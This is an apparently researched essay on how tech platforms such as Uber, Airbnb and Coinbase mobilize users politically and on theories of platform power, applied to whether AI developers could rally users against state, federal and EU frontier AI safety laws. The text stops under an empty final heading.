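# When technology firms mobilize users against AI safety rules

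## What user mobilization is and which AI rules it could affect

User mobilization is a company's effort to get its users to press lawmakers for what the company wants. Uber has asked its riders to contact legislators about ride-hailing rules. Netflix, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) urged their users to speak up over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and TikTok called on its users when it faced legislation that could ban the app. Columbia Business School groups these cases together in its account of research by its professor Lori Yue, Yuni Wen of Oxford and Edward Walker of UCLA. Companies used the tactic before apps existed, but digital platforms made it easier, mostly because the companies that run them know who their users are and where they live.

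AI developers now have audiences on that scale. *Intelligence as a Utility*, a newsletter from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reported that nearly 1 billion people regularly use the company's products. These developers also face new AI safety rules, which are laws that require developers of powerful models to test, report on, secure or accept outside checks of them in order to prevent serious harm. The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted such rules, and Congress has debated since 2025 whether to override the state rules.

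### Lobbying, election money and astroturfing

Direct lobbying is contact between a company's own representatives and lawmakers. A lobbyist can explain in private why a clause is unworkable and offer other wording, but cannot show that anyone outside the company cares. Campaign spending tries to influence who holds office. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A company with plenty of money but indifferent customers can lobby and spend on campaigns, but would fail at user mobilization because it needs customers who will act.

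Corporate grassroots lobbying means recruiting, funding and coordinating citizens to campaign for a company's aims. User mobilization is the part of it that draws on people who use the company's product. Companies also organize other people, such as employees, suppliers and neighbors of a planned factory.

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign that a sponsor organized or faked as if it had arisen among citizens on its own. A company that organizes real people openly is not astroturfing. When Uber's app asks riders to write to their legislators, for example, every rider can see that the request comes from Uber. If a "citizens' committee" secretly funded by Uber sent those riders the same request, that would be astroturfing, even though the riders were real and agreed to it. The distinction is less clear to legislators, who may mistake a pre-written email for a spontaneous letter because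 it goes out under the rider's name and need not mention the company that drafted it.

### One campaign, step by step

Columbia Business School describes how Uber mobilized its riders. The company used messages in its app to send them to online petition sites, which relayed their support to legislators. During the campaign over Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let companies classify gig workers as independent contractors, the app also showed riders an advertisement urging a yes vote, with a button that opened an explanation of what was "at stake."

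Uber first makes a list of the accounts in the state or city where a decision is coming. This takes little more than a database search, because riders supplied their names and locations when they signed up. A firm that sells through shops often does not know who its customers are, and would have to buy or build such a list. Users do nothing at this stage and probably do not know it has happened.

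The company then sends its message as an in-app notice, which needs no postage or advertising slot. The main drawback is lost goodwill, because someone who opened the app to get a car home is shown a political message. A company that did this every week would annoy the people it depends on. Users can read the notice in a few seconds or dismiss it with one tap.

A user who taps through lands on a petition or a draft email. The company or a contractor has already written the text, and software matches the user's address to the right representative. The company spends about the same on this whether a thousand people sign or a million. Yue describes the user's part as "just a few clicks," since the user no longer has to find out who the legislator is or compose anything. The user gives up a name, an address and, unless the page allows editing, control over the words.

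Finally, the message reaches the legislator's office, where staff have to open, count and perhaps answer it. Public employees therefore do a good share of the work. The company also loses control at this stage. Yue warns that users may "go rogue" and say something other than what the company wanted.

She says mobilizing users can cost less than hiring lobbyists, but the company that pays for it does not keep all of the benefit. Uber and Lyft held about 90 percent of the ride-hailing market in the period she studied. Uber did the most lobbying and mobilizing, but Lyft also gained a great deal because a change in regulation applies to every firm in the industry. Similarly, a law that covers all large AI developers would give each of them a reason to leave the mobilizing to a rival, whose users might tire of being asked to help.

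### Why a lawmaker might care

The simplest reason is that users are voters. Someone who writes from a home address in the district can help vote the legislator out at the next election, unlike most visiting lobbyists.

The other reason is strength of feeling. A poll can show that most people like a service without showing whether any of them would change their vote over it. Writing to a legislator takes some effort, so a message is some evidence that the sender cares. But platforms compete to reduce that effort. Each step a company removes brings in more messages and makes each one weaker evidence of how its sender feels. Ten thousand one-tap emails may come from voters who feel strongly or from people who just wanted to clear a notice off the screen.

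A burst of mail also brings an obscure bill to the attention of people who had not been following it, which may not help the company behind the mail. Yue argues that mobilization draws legislators' attention to constituents' concerns generally, including those the company would rather not raise.

### The state laws

Three American states regulate frontier developers directly. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, identifies the laws as California's Senate Bill 53, by Wiener; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores; and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, by Representative Daniel Didech. All three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and rely mainly on disclosure.

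SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. The largest companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

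New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to file disclosures, report safety incidents and publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the final text on March 27, 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

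Illinois went further than either. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the duties to keep a safety framework and submit to audits begin a year later. The auditors will check each company against its own published standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) presents this as the crucial part of the law, but it also limits the law, since a company that writes an undemanding framework and follows it should pass.

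Illinois's SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI endorsed the bill, saying that it advanced an emerging national framework, so any campaign to mobilize ChatGPT's users against the bill would have had to proceed without the company's support.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the states have together set a national standard in practice, because developers will operate the same systems there as everywhere else. Repeal in one state would therefore save a developer very little, and developers would gain more from federal action.

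### The European rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies to these companies. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks found, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Openly released models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so open-source developers already have an exemption to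 defend.

### The federal attempts at preemption

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides state or local law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. House Republican leaders then considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) described that plan in November. The defense bill text released on December 7 did not include preemption.

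Four days later, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, and EPIC disputes that a president or an agency can preempt state law.

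The Great American AI Act was the first bipartisan attempt to settle the matter by legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill. The draft combined federal transparency duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. More than a hundred organizations, including unions, consumer groups and artists' associations, signed Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They mainly argued that developing a model can't be clearly separated from deploying it. If a state forbids chatbots from helping with bioweapons, a company complies largely by training its model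 differently, so it can argue that the law regulates development and is therefore preempted.

The sponsors returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such a company would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order said otherwise, the suspension would also cover versions that other people had made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, so open-source developers have a direct stake in the bill even though it was written for large companies.

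The bill's preemption clause covers risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* takes this to mean new state laws. But neither the clause nor the bill's definitions set a date from which an obligation counts as new, so what would happen to the three existing laws is less certain than that reading suggests. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over government purchasing.

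Congress had passed no preemption statute by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal one. H.R. 9925 lapses if this Congress ends without passing it. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new AI regulation would still have to survive a presidential veto.

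A developer that wanted to mobilize its users against these rules could therefore ask them to oppose the next state bill, demand a single national standard, or resist a federal bill it thought too strict. But it would first have to get them interested. Riders could see that taxi rules might take away a service they used, whereas a published safety framework changes nothing on a chatbot user's screen. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, may also have trouble reaching users, because a person running a copy at home may have no account through which the developer can send a message. Could AI developers or open-source communities still do to these rules what ride-hailing firms did to taxi rules?

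## The view that loyal users give platforms political power

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), an article in *Comparative Political Studies* by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, traces influence like Uber's over taxi rules to users' attachment to a service. They call this influence platform power and distinguish it from the influence a company gets by spending money or threatening to leave. They argue that politicians leave a popular platform alone because they expect voters to be angry if it stops working as it does now. A petition in an app makes this power visible, but a company that has it may get its way without asking its users to do anything.

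### Money, investment and their limits

Political scientists had already described two ways in which business influences government. One is instrumental power, which companies gain through deliberate political work such as hiring lobbyists, giving to campaigns, and supplying lawmakers with information and draft bills. Technology companies plainly have it. American internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in 2017, three times as much as in 2009, and Amazon's spending rose from $2.5 million to roughly $13 million in five years. But Culpepper and Thelen doubt that instrumental power is the main source of these companies' influence, because the debate already favors the companies when their lobbyists enter it.

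Lobbying money may also buy these companies less influence than one might think. Valdez (2023), in *The politics of Uber*, points out that after 2014 Google increased its lobbying spending in Brussels by 240 percent and Facebook by 150 percent, while the European Union became the world's leading technology regulator. This doesn't prove that lobbying fails, since companies also spend more when they face tougher rules.

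Structural power comes from the economy's dependence on private investment. If a government raises taxes or tightens rules, companies may move or invest less. Growth and employment then suffer, and voters blame the government. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this a "punishing recoil." Companies don't have to make threats, because politicians can foresee the consequences. Later researchers found that this power varies considerably between countries and companies, partly because many companies can't easily leave.

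The idea fits a carmaker choosing between two sites better than it fits Google or Facebook, which employ relatively few people. Nobody expects either company to stop promoting its services because a government has regulated it. Uber's threat to leave is also weak, as Valdez argues, because the company can't serve riders in Madrid without operating there and because its appeal to travelers depends on operating in as many cities as possible.

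### How platform power works

Culpepper and Thelen agree with the structural account that politicians hold back even when no one lobbies them, but they give a different reason. In their view, politicians fear that constituents who lose a cheap ride or next-day delivery will blame whoever voted for the rule, so some restrictions never become bills.

Culpepper and Thelen think a company gains political power when its customers are both loyal to it and dependent on it. People love Lego but could manage without it, and they depended on U.S. Steel without feeling any affection for it. They also depend on their electricity company, but because it could overcharge them, they want the state to keep it in check. Dependence on a disliked company thus creates demand for regulation, while dependence on a well-liked one makes people wary of regulation. The company also has to be large, though it need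 not be a monopoly.

This makes platform power hard to condemn as a simple abuse. Scholars traditionally looked for business power where companies got something the public or the government opposed. But platform companies often get what they want because the public wants it too, so a legislator who declines to restrict Uber may just be representing riders.

Culpepper and Thelen support this view with opinion data from 2018. In the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 74 percent of respondents trusted the technology sector to do what is right, while no other industry scored above 62 percent. A Pew survey that year asked Americans who should restrict false information online, even if doing so limited freedom of information. Fifty-six percent wanted technology companies to do it, and 39 percent wanted the government to. The Pew survey followed the controversy over false news in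 the 2016 presidential election, so the companies' part in spreading it had not turned most people toward government regulation.

The theory also explains why platform companies use unusual tactics. Big companies have generally preferred to settle regulation quietly with specialist agencies, where technical knowledge matters more than popularity. Platform companies are more willing to fight in public because they think they can win. Uber, for example, appealed to riders through its app. Riders had little reason to organize on their own because each stood to lose only a little, so Uber organized them.

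### The conditions, and why cities restricted Airbnb more than Uber

Culpepper and Thelen don't set out a checklist, but their argument relies on five conditions:

1. Users depend on the service, so losing it would disrupt their lives.
2. They vote in the place where officials make the rule.
3. The company can reach them directly.
4. The rule threatens something they enjoy.
5. They trust the company enough to take its side.

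Uber met all five conditions in many American cities. Its riders were mostly local, regular users who could vote against a mayor who restricted it. Airbnb could also message its customers, and strict limits on short rentals would have affected them. But out-of-town guests, such as a family from Ohio renting an apartment in Manhattan for a week, can't vote in New York City.

Airbnb's opponents did have votes there. Hotel unions, hotel owners, tenants, senior citizens and advocates of affordable housing formed a coalition called Share Better and ran a $3 million campaign against the company. Airbnb tried to rally its hosts, who were local, but started too late. Similar conflicts in San Francisco, New Orleans, Seattle and Berlin led to registration requirements, limits on the length of stays and other restrictions. Culpepper and Thelen conclude that mayors in several countries imposed more rules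 on Airbnb than on Uber because politicians give in more easily to platforms whose users are their own voters.

Airbnb may have lost because it had more opponents rather than because its customers lived elsewhere. Short-term rentals can take homes off the market, which gives a city's tenants a reason to object, whereas Uber's most determined opponents were taxi companies. *The politics of platform capitalism* (Seidl, 2022) gives some support to this explanation. Seidl studied the regulation of Uber in New York using discourse network analysis, which maps which participants in a debate share which arguments. He found that regulation succeeded or failed depending on whether its supporters or opponents could assemble a broad coalition.

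Airbnb responded by taking its case to the European Union, where it could claim to speak for travelers across the continent. The European Commission issued interpretations of EU law that let platforms withhold data from local authorities and required cities to seek the Commission's approval for caps on rentals. This success only partly fits the theory, because Culpepper and Thelen expect platforms to have less power over officials who are insulated from voters, and travelers don't elect the Commission. Airbnb seems to have gained from a reputation for representing consumers, which helps with lobbying but differs from making politicians fear losing votes.

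### How the alliance with users breaks

Culpepper and Thelen compare public support for platforms to what political scientists called the "permissive consensus" in the early decades of European integration. People broadly approved of the project, so their leaders had room to make deals. This consensus ended after the Maastricht Treaty prepared the way for a single currency and brought Europe into national arguments over public spending and borrowing. Platform companies enjoy similar goodwill, which is widespread but not very strong. Culpepper and Thelen expect it to give way in two situations.

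Users' loyalty to a platform can weaken when they discover that the company's interests conflict with their own. In 2013 the European Parliament was working on new privacy legislation, which companies were lobbying hard to shape and the public was mostly ignoring. Edward Snowden then revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through Google, Facebook and other companies. Users learned that free services had exposed them to surveillance they hadn't known about, and the outcry helped to strengthen the law, the General Data Protection Regulation.

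Some unpleasant facts about a company do not have this effect. Amazon's fast, cheap delivery depends partly on harsh working conditions, so its customers benefit from those conditions and have a reason not to look closely at them.

The consensus can also break when people start to think as citizens rather than consumers, even if the company has not harmed them personally. In Denmark, taxi companies argued that Uber's low prices rested on tax evasion by its drivers. The country's largest union, 3F, hired a public relations firm, which made comic films about an Uber enthusiast named Poul Uberman, whose colleagues and mother-in-law, a nursing home resident, pointed out that Uber was undermining the services they relied on. The films drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber lost the argument, which was now about who pays for the welfare state, even though Danes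 still had the same interest in cheap rides.

Thelen thinks the alliance is easier to build in the United States. In an interview with the political science publication Good Authority during the Proposition 22 campaign, she pointed to fragmented regulation, abundant investment capital and antitrust law that favors low prices. American unions are also weak, so fewer organizations can do what 3F did. Her later history of American retailing, *Attention, Shoppers!*, traces the country's reliance on large, cheap retailers to the late nineteenth century. Some of the apparent power of apps may therefore come from an older American habit of siding with low-price sellers.

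Officials who don't face elections can also withstand a campaign even while users still support the company. In 2015 Facebook wanted to offer Indians a free but limited selection of internet services called Free Basics. It spent $45 million on publicity and urged users to send comments to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator objected that Facebook was turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll," and in February 2016 it ruled against the plan. For this reason, Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be the most durable check on platform power, while they suspect that angry users soon forget.

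### Tests and criticisms

Culpepper and Thelen describe their article as mainly conceptual, and its cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Wen, Walker and Yue observe in *By the People and for the People* that systematic evidence on whether mobilizing constituents works was also scarce. Platforms' power to deter politicians quietly is even harder to study, because a bill that a legislator decided not to introduce leaves no record. Researchers therefore mostly see the cases in which politicians were not deterred.

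One of those cases was the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets transparency, due process and accountability rules for how platforms moderate users' posts. In *Platform lobbying*, Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) reconstructed the companies' campaign from the law's announcement in 2019 to its adoption in 2022. They used documents released under freedom of information rules, the EU's register of lobbyists, press coverage and reports by watchdog groups. They sorted what they found into five strategies: meeting officials, building coalitions, mobilizing users and other stakeholders, public relations, and funding sympathetic research or organizations.

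Mobilizing users was the one tactic the researchers could not find. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok, Apple and X apparently sent European users no notifications about the law and put no banners in their apps. They lobbied in more traditional ways. Google reported 33 meetings with the European Commission in 2020. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google all funded Allied for Startups, a group that suddenly became active on the law that year and commissioned research on its effects. Facebook spent almost €7 million on related newspaper advertisements in Germany in the first nine months of 2021. Before the Commission had published a draft, Google paid for a study that predicted the law would reduce economic output by about €85 billion.

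Gorwa and colleagues suggest that Europeans may be less inclined to side with American technology companies, that the Commission has no voters of its own to fear, and that consumer organizations were campaigning on the other side. They didn't try to measure how much any strategy affected the law, and much lobbying happens in private. The absence of notifications is still fairly convincing evidence, because a message to millions of phones is hard to keep secret.

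The study is evidence against the idea that users are these companies' main political tool everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the five conditions, because Europeans could expect to keep using Instagram and YouTube under the new law and so had little to be angry about. Culpepper and Thelen concede that consumers have no reason in principle to oppose a rule that doesn't inconvenience them. They still assume that consumers are generally averse to regulation, partly because people often say they value privacy and then give it up for a small discount.

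Surveys give some reason to doubt that assumption. Consumer Reports polled 3,219 American adults about online platforms such as Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and about six in ten supported some government regulation of them. Caleb Watney, then a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in the institute's *Most People Don’t Like Giving Big Tech More Power* that breaking up large companies sounds good until people realize they could lose services they use. Both could be right, in which case a politician would have little to fear from regulating a platform in general but a lot to fear from a rule that visibly made it worse.

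Valdez argues more broadly that Culpepper and Thelen study only platforms that had already become powerful. This criticism is a little unfair, since they also discuss Denmark and India. She also says they neglect everyone except consumers, although drivers, sellers and public agencies come to depend on platforms too. She proposes instead the concept of "infrastructural power," which a company gains by becoming an intermediary that many different groups need.

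She compares Uber in three cities to show how earlier regulation limits that power. New York had no cap on private-hire cars when Uber arrived in 2011, so the company could expand quickly, and the city later managed to impose only temporary restrictions. Madrid allowed one private-hire license for every 30 taxi licenses and eventually imposed permanent restrictions. Berlin kept its rules so strict that Uber became an app for booking ordinary taxis, and riders never had the chance to depend on the service Uber wanted to offer. Users' dependence is therefore partly a result of earlier regulation, and a government that acts before a product spreads will face less resistance than one that waits.

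Other scholars put less weight on users. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe the American politics of Uber as a conflict between a challenger and established businesses. Thelen found in her earlier article, *Regulating Uber*, that the company set off fights over different issues in the United States, Germany and Sweden, and that the issue affected the outcome. Kemmerling and Trampusch examined 120 large firms in *Digital power resources (DPR)* and argue that data and digital infrastructure give companies political resources in every sector, not just among platforms. A company that sells AI mainly to other businesses might have that kind of power without a devoted public.

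### An AI assistant against the five conditions

Writers on AI tend to use "platform power" for something other than the political influence of loyal users. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) is about the control platforms could gain as intermediaries if they ran the AI agents people use. Dieuwertje Luitse's "Platform power in AI," one of the articles listed in the *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power*, is about cloud infrastructure. No published study seems to have tested whether the loyalty of AI users deters lawmakers, so any conclusion has to be extrapolated from ride-hailing, retail and social media.

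Suppose a general-purpose assistant has more than a billion users and its developer faces safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's products have nearly reached that number of users.

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Users depend on the service | Unknown |
| They vote where officials make the rule | Met for American laws |
| The company can reach them directly | Met |
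| The rule threatens something they enjoy | Unmet |
| They trust the company | Unknown |

Reaching users is the easy part of mobilizing them, since the developer has their accounts and an app on their phones. But the developer would not reach people who use its model through another company's product.

Many of the billion users live abroad and can't vote in the United States, but a service of that size almost certainly has users in every congressional district. Its users would help the company less against state laws. If developers run the same system everywhere, a California law affects users in Texas, who can't vote in California. A developer that wanted to mobilize all its American users would do better in Congress, much as Airbnb did better in Brussels than in Barcelona. In Europe, the Commission's distance from voters would be an obstacle, as it may have been for the companies that opposed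 the Digital Services Act.

Having a billion users shows that an assistant is popular, but those users may not depend on it. Someone who asks it for recipes could switch to a rival in a minute. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, argues that people are more locked in than they realize, because an assistant serves them better as it learns about them. It also says that businesses building on large models complain of high switching costs, but it offers no measurements. The ease of switching would matter less if a rule made every assistant worse at once, because users would have no better alternative. Valdez's comparison is also encouraging for developers. Their products spread widely before most of the safety laws took effect, which puts them closer to Uber's position in New York than in Berlin.

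Culpepper and Thelen's figures on trust don't show whether the last condition is met, because they date from 2018 and cover the technology sector as a whole. People can also rely on an assistant every day without trusting its maker to decide which risks are acceptable. Finding out what AI users think of safety rules would require surveys.

The developer's biggest difficulty in mobilizing users is that the current disclosure and audit laws take nothing away from them. The Digital Services Act doesn't either, and much larger consumer platforms apparently never tried to mobilize anyone over it. By contrast, people who relied on a model would notice immediately if the Secretary of Commerce suspended it under the FRONTIER Act. But they would also hear that the government thought the model could cause a catastrophe, which might lead them to think more like citizens who could be in danger than like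 customers who had lost a service.

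## Two rival views: support made by the company, or citizens speaking for themselves

Culpepper and Thelen think politicians fear users' attachment to a service even when the company does nothing to encourage it. Critics of corporate grassroots lobbying think this attachment would have little political effect without the organizers, databases and money that companies provide. Defenders reply that users who write to a legislator are citizens with their own interests, and that those interests are just as real when a company helps express them.

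Both sides can point to Airbnb's 2015 campaign in San Francisco against Proposition F, a ballot measure that would have capped many short-term rentals at 75 nights a year. Airbnb spent more than $8 million to defeat it, according to the sociologist Luke Yates in *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation* (2021). The company said its team made 32,000 phone calls to the city's 6,500 hosts and persuaded several hundred of them to come to protests and hearings. Afterwards Chris Lehane, the Airbnb policy chief who later joined OpenAI, compared the political power of the company's users to that of the National Rifle Association. He promised 100 host clubs across the United States within a year.

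### How Airbnb chose and coached its hosts

Yates interviewed 21 former members of Airbnb's public policy staff, who had worked across 14 countries in North America and Europe. Fifteen had been "community organizers," whose job was to set up Home Sharing Clubs and get members to press for the rules Airbnb wanted.

An organizer usually started by phoning every host in a city. The ideal recruit rented out a single home or a spare room, needed the income and had a sympathetic story, such as an illness, a bereavement or a lost job. Organizers avoided landlords with several properties. "My mission was actually to keep them away," one said. Those landlords were the main reason cities wanted new rules, and also a large part of Airbnb's business. In the figures Yates cites, professional accommodation made up 59 percent of the company's listings worldwide and single rooms only 8 percent.

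Organizers then won the host's trust over what some of them called three "dates". The first was lunch or a drink, with no political request. The second was at the host's home or a nearby café, where the organizer asked about family, work and money troubles. The requests grew from signing a petition to writing to a politician, and organizers finally asked a chosen few to testify at a public hearing. Before an important hearing, Airbnb rehearsed the speakers and sometimes flew in staff from other cities to help. It also chartered buses and made signs. One organizer had to change out of her Airbnb T-shirt at a protest because the company didn't want people to know its employees were there.

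The hosts did not always agree with Airbnb. Many who rented out one room wanted tougher rules for landlords with fifteen apartments. Organizers steered them toward other points, and a manager might speak to anyone who kept straying from those points. One new organizer, whose bosses wanted fifteen hosts at an event, brought about 200. She estimated that 70 percent of their hatred was for city hall and 30 percent for Airbnb.

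This selection is stronger evidence for the critics' view than the money is. Even if every host who testified told the truth, the council would still have gotten a false picture of who rents out homes on Airbnb.

Yates's evidence has limits. He interviewed the staff but not the hosts they recruited, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, supported his report. But he checked the interviews against one another and against more than 110 job advertisements. Only about a quarter of his interviewees opposed the practice outright, so they were not all disgruntled.

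Airbnb answered that it had announced the clubs at a press conference in 2015 and that they "have always worked closely with our teams." That is hard to reconcile with its website, which called the clubs independent and host-led. The word "movement" also overstates the clubs' size. Airbnb claimed more than 400 clubs with 3,000 members in total, or seven or eight each, and many seem to have existed only on paper. The active ones were mostly in cities that were trying to regulate the company.

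### Four forms of corporate grassroots lobbying

Airbnb's clubs were unusually elaborate. Yates found four forms of corporate grassroots lobbying among platform companies, and the University of Manchester's *How platform businesses mobilize their users and allies* (2023) lists the names he settled on:

- Temporary mobilization asks users for one quick act when a rule threatens the company. After officials in Santa Monica filed a criminal complaint against the scooter company Bird, its app gave riders a button for emailing city lawmakers.
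- In a grassroots alliance, the company supports an existing civic group, which then campaigns for it. Uber donated to Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and the group organized letters against a California bill that would have required Uber to carry commercial insurance.
- A front group is one that the company creates and coordinates but that appears independent. Yates puts the Home Sharing Clubs here.
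- Curated storytelling means picking users whose lives make the company look good, then helping them shape what they say to officials and reporters.

Temporary mobilization is cheap and fairly open. The other three take months of paid work and are harder for an outsider to spot.

In a later book chapter, *The Practices of Platform Power*, Yates (2025) disputes Culpepper and Thelen's claim that platforms have brought a new kind of power into politics. He uses "platform power" to mean the mobilizing itself and argues that platforms adapted methods that tobacco, drug and oil companies had used for decades. He thinks they did so because housing and labor movements were increasingly beating them. He judges their success in building movements of their own to be "only partial," a more modest claim than critics of these campaigns often make.

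### The consultants who sell such campaigns

Edward Walker has studied public affairs consulting, the older industry from which platform companies borrowed. He searched the consultants' client lists for the 444 publicly traded companies in the 2007 Fortune 500 and found 174 of them, or 39 percent (Walker 2014, Appendix 5). Walmart, IBM, AT&T and Pfizer were among those that appeared most often. The 2007 list predates Airbnb, and platform companies have often hired their own organizers instead of using consultants.

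According to Walker's *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012), many of the consultants used to run election campaigns and needed income between elections. Companies facing protest or controversy tend to hire them. Walmart, for example, tried to open a store in New York City with the help of a "community action network" of Black community leaders, low-income residents and labor groups. It had not succeeded by 2012, although similar efforts had helped it open stores in Washington and Chicago.

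Walker objects that such campaigns make politics more unequal, because consultants look for people who are likely to take part, and those people are mostly educated, partisan and already active. This criticism fits Airbnb less well. Its organizers looked for hosts who were short of money, and several San Francisco hosts told reporters they had never been very political before.

### Stand With Crypto and the search for crypto voters

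Stand With Crypto shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has created public support or organized people who already agreed with it. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched the nonprofit in August 2023. Supporters sign up online, look up letter grades for politicians and email their members of Congress through the site. Within a few months 80,000 people had donated about $2 million, half of it from Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong (CoinDesk's *Coinbase-Backed Advocacy Group Enlists Crypto Masses, Raises $2M From 80,000* (2023)). The others gave about $12 each on average. A critic would point to Armstrong's share as a sign that the company made the support, while a defender would point to the number of small donors as a sign that citizens were speaking for themselves.

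By March 2026 Stand With Crypto (2026) claimed 2.6 million "advocates," chapters in all 50 states and 925,000 emails to Congress in the previous year. That is about one email a year for every three members. An earlier campaign gives a better idea of how many members will act. In December 2024 the group asked them to oppose the renomination of Caroline Crenshaw to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Block's *Stand with Crypto advocates flood Senate with 107,000 emails* (2024) reported that 52,000 of them wrote, fewer than 3 percent of the roughly 1.9 million members at the time. That many people can still get the attention of Senate offices, but the membership figure is a poor measure of how many voters care. In *Issue 62* of her newsletter, the writer Molly White accused the group of fudging its numbers.

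The grades show politicians that crypto owners are watching them. A source at the group told Unchained, a crypto news site, that a vote counts for more than a statement and a policy paper for more than a tweet, but did not say what earns an A or an F. The site's reporter Veronica Irwin later identified the source as Logan Dobson, the group's executive director, who had asked not to be named.

This work matters only if some people choose candidates based on crypto. Fortune (2024) doubted that they do, since most crypto owners probably care more about taxes, immigration or war. Coinbase's policy chief replied that the company's polls had found a crypto constituency and that more than 300,000 people had already signed up. Semafor reported that in a later poll released by Stand With Crypto, almost half of crypto owners said they would back a candidate who shared their views on crypto even if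 they disagreed on other issues. But respondents can say this without having to act on it, and White, in *Annotated*, argues that the industry designs its polls to get the answers it wants.

Senators gave mixed accounts of crypto voters in Punchbowl News' *On the hunt for the crypto faithful*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona said the bloc was real and could matter in close races, though its size was debatable. Andy Kim of New Jersey could recall only one or two people telling him crypto was their first priority. Kim doesn't take corporate PAC money, yet he voted for the GENIUS Act, the industry's first big win in Congress, so neither pressure from constituents nor campaign donations obviously explains his vote.

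The group's own influence is hard to measure because Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, also spends heavily on elections. A politician who softens on crypto might fear the voters, the advertisements or both. Researchers will have the same difficulty with Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to an AI industry super PAC.

### The case that users speak for themselves

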